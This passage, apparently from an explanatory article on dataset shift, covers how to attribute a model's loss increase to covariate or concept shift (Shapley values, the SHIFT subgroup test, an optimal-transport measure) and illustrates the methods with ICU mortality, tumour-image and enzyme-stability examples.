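The model that predicts 2X improves because the relation has moved towards it. For the model that predicts X, the change in X alone would not increase the loss. The change in X is assigned 0.5 because it increases the loss caused by the new slope, and averaging over the orders in which the two changes can be made assigns half of that joint effect to each.

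After averaging, the attribution no longer depends on order, but it still depends on which mechanisms one lists. In the clinic's outbreak, the error of predicting "everyone is well" rose from 10% to 30%. If the mechanisms are P(X) and P(Y|X), the Shapley values are 6.5 points for X and 13.5 for Y|X. If they are P(Y) and P(X|Y), all 20 points go to P(Y), which is correct for an outbreak. Zhang and colleagues give a similar pair of cases, in which a covariate shift and a label shift raise the loss by the same amount. They conclude that the attribution problem cannot be solved without the causal graph, which generally cannot be learned from data alone. Their method also assumes that every variable in the graph is recorded.

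They applied it to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and used in the South. The loss was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They had removed some of the older patients from the training data to create a known shift. They had only 250 patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in loss to age. After they added older patients from the Midwest and retrained, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on the two data sets merged. It is a fair test of whether the method finds a planted shift, but this shift was easy to repair because older Midwestern patients were available.

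In another test they used the tumour images from five hospitals in WILDS. They treated the image as the cause of the label, because pathologists assign labels after looking at the images. They attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to the change in P(X) and little to the change in P(Y|X). This is plausible because pathologists at different hospitals should largely agree on what a tumour looks like. But the hospitals use different scanners, and where few images from one hospital resemble those from another, there is little data for estimating a change in P(Y|X).

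### Subgroups behind a small average loss

An average loss of accuracy can hide which people are affected. In the example with two age groups, the new relation doesn't lower accuracy for young people but lowers it by 20 points for older ones, whichever convention is used to divide the total. Singh and colleagues imagine a model for unplanned hospital readmissions that is right 85% of the time in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point drop could be a small loss for everyone or a 20-point loss for a tenth of the patients.

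Their test for harmed subgroups, called SHIFT, needs no causal graph. A domain expert first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth acting on, so that the test doesn't flag trivial differences. If the first round finds a harmed subgroup, the second round takes each small set of variables, calculates what the loss would be if only those variables had shifted, and tests whether this accounts for the loss in every subgroup.

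The second round has to be read differently from an ordinary test because it keeps a set of variables as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. With few patients, the data can rule out very little, so many explanations remain and an expert has to check which one is true.

### Inputs that occur in only one place

All these calculations compare labels for the same input in source and target. If the source contained only people up to 25 and the target only older people, p(x)q(x) would be zero everywhere and the shared distribution would not exist. The change in P(Y|X) would then be undefined, not just hard to estimate, because the source has no P(Y|X) for a 40-year-old. Any value would be consistent with the source distribution, so the size of the shift would depend on the value one chose.

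Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this by comparing neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport, which moves the source inputs onto the target inputs with the smallest average distance, and so pairs each source input with nearby target inputs. A small added penalty makes the pairing unique. The average distance moved measures the shift in X, and the average difference between the label distributions within the pairs measures the shift in Y|X. If source and target have the same inputs, without the penalty each input pairs with itself and the measure agrees with the usual one.

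When the source and target share no inputs, the new measure is still well defined but means something different. Suppose everyone in the source is 20 and 30% of them have jobs, while everyone in the target is 40 and 80% have jobs. The measure of the Y|X shift is 0.5, and it would be 0.5 even if employment depended on age in the same way in both places, which most people would call a pure covariate shift.

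Chen and Xia use the two measures to show that the target error is at most the source error, plus a constant times the shift in X, plus another constant times the shift in Y|X. The constants depend on how steeply the model's output and the loss can change. To estimate the Y|X shift from data, they compare the individual labels within the pairs, which biases the estimate when labels are partly random. If everyone's label were a coin toss in both places, half of the pairs would disagree, and the estimate would be 0.5 even though there was no shift. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears when the input determines the label, but in employment records the input is far from determining the label.

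They tested the bound on a contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes, with 60 enzyme families as the source and 120 others as targets. Overall, the bound stayed just above the actual error. They conclude that the contestants did poorly because of a large Y|X shift between families. That figure would also include measurement noise and real differences between similar enzymes, so it may overstate the change in P(Y|X). On the picture styles of PACS, the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error during training.
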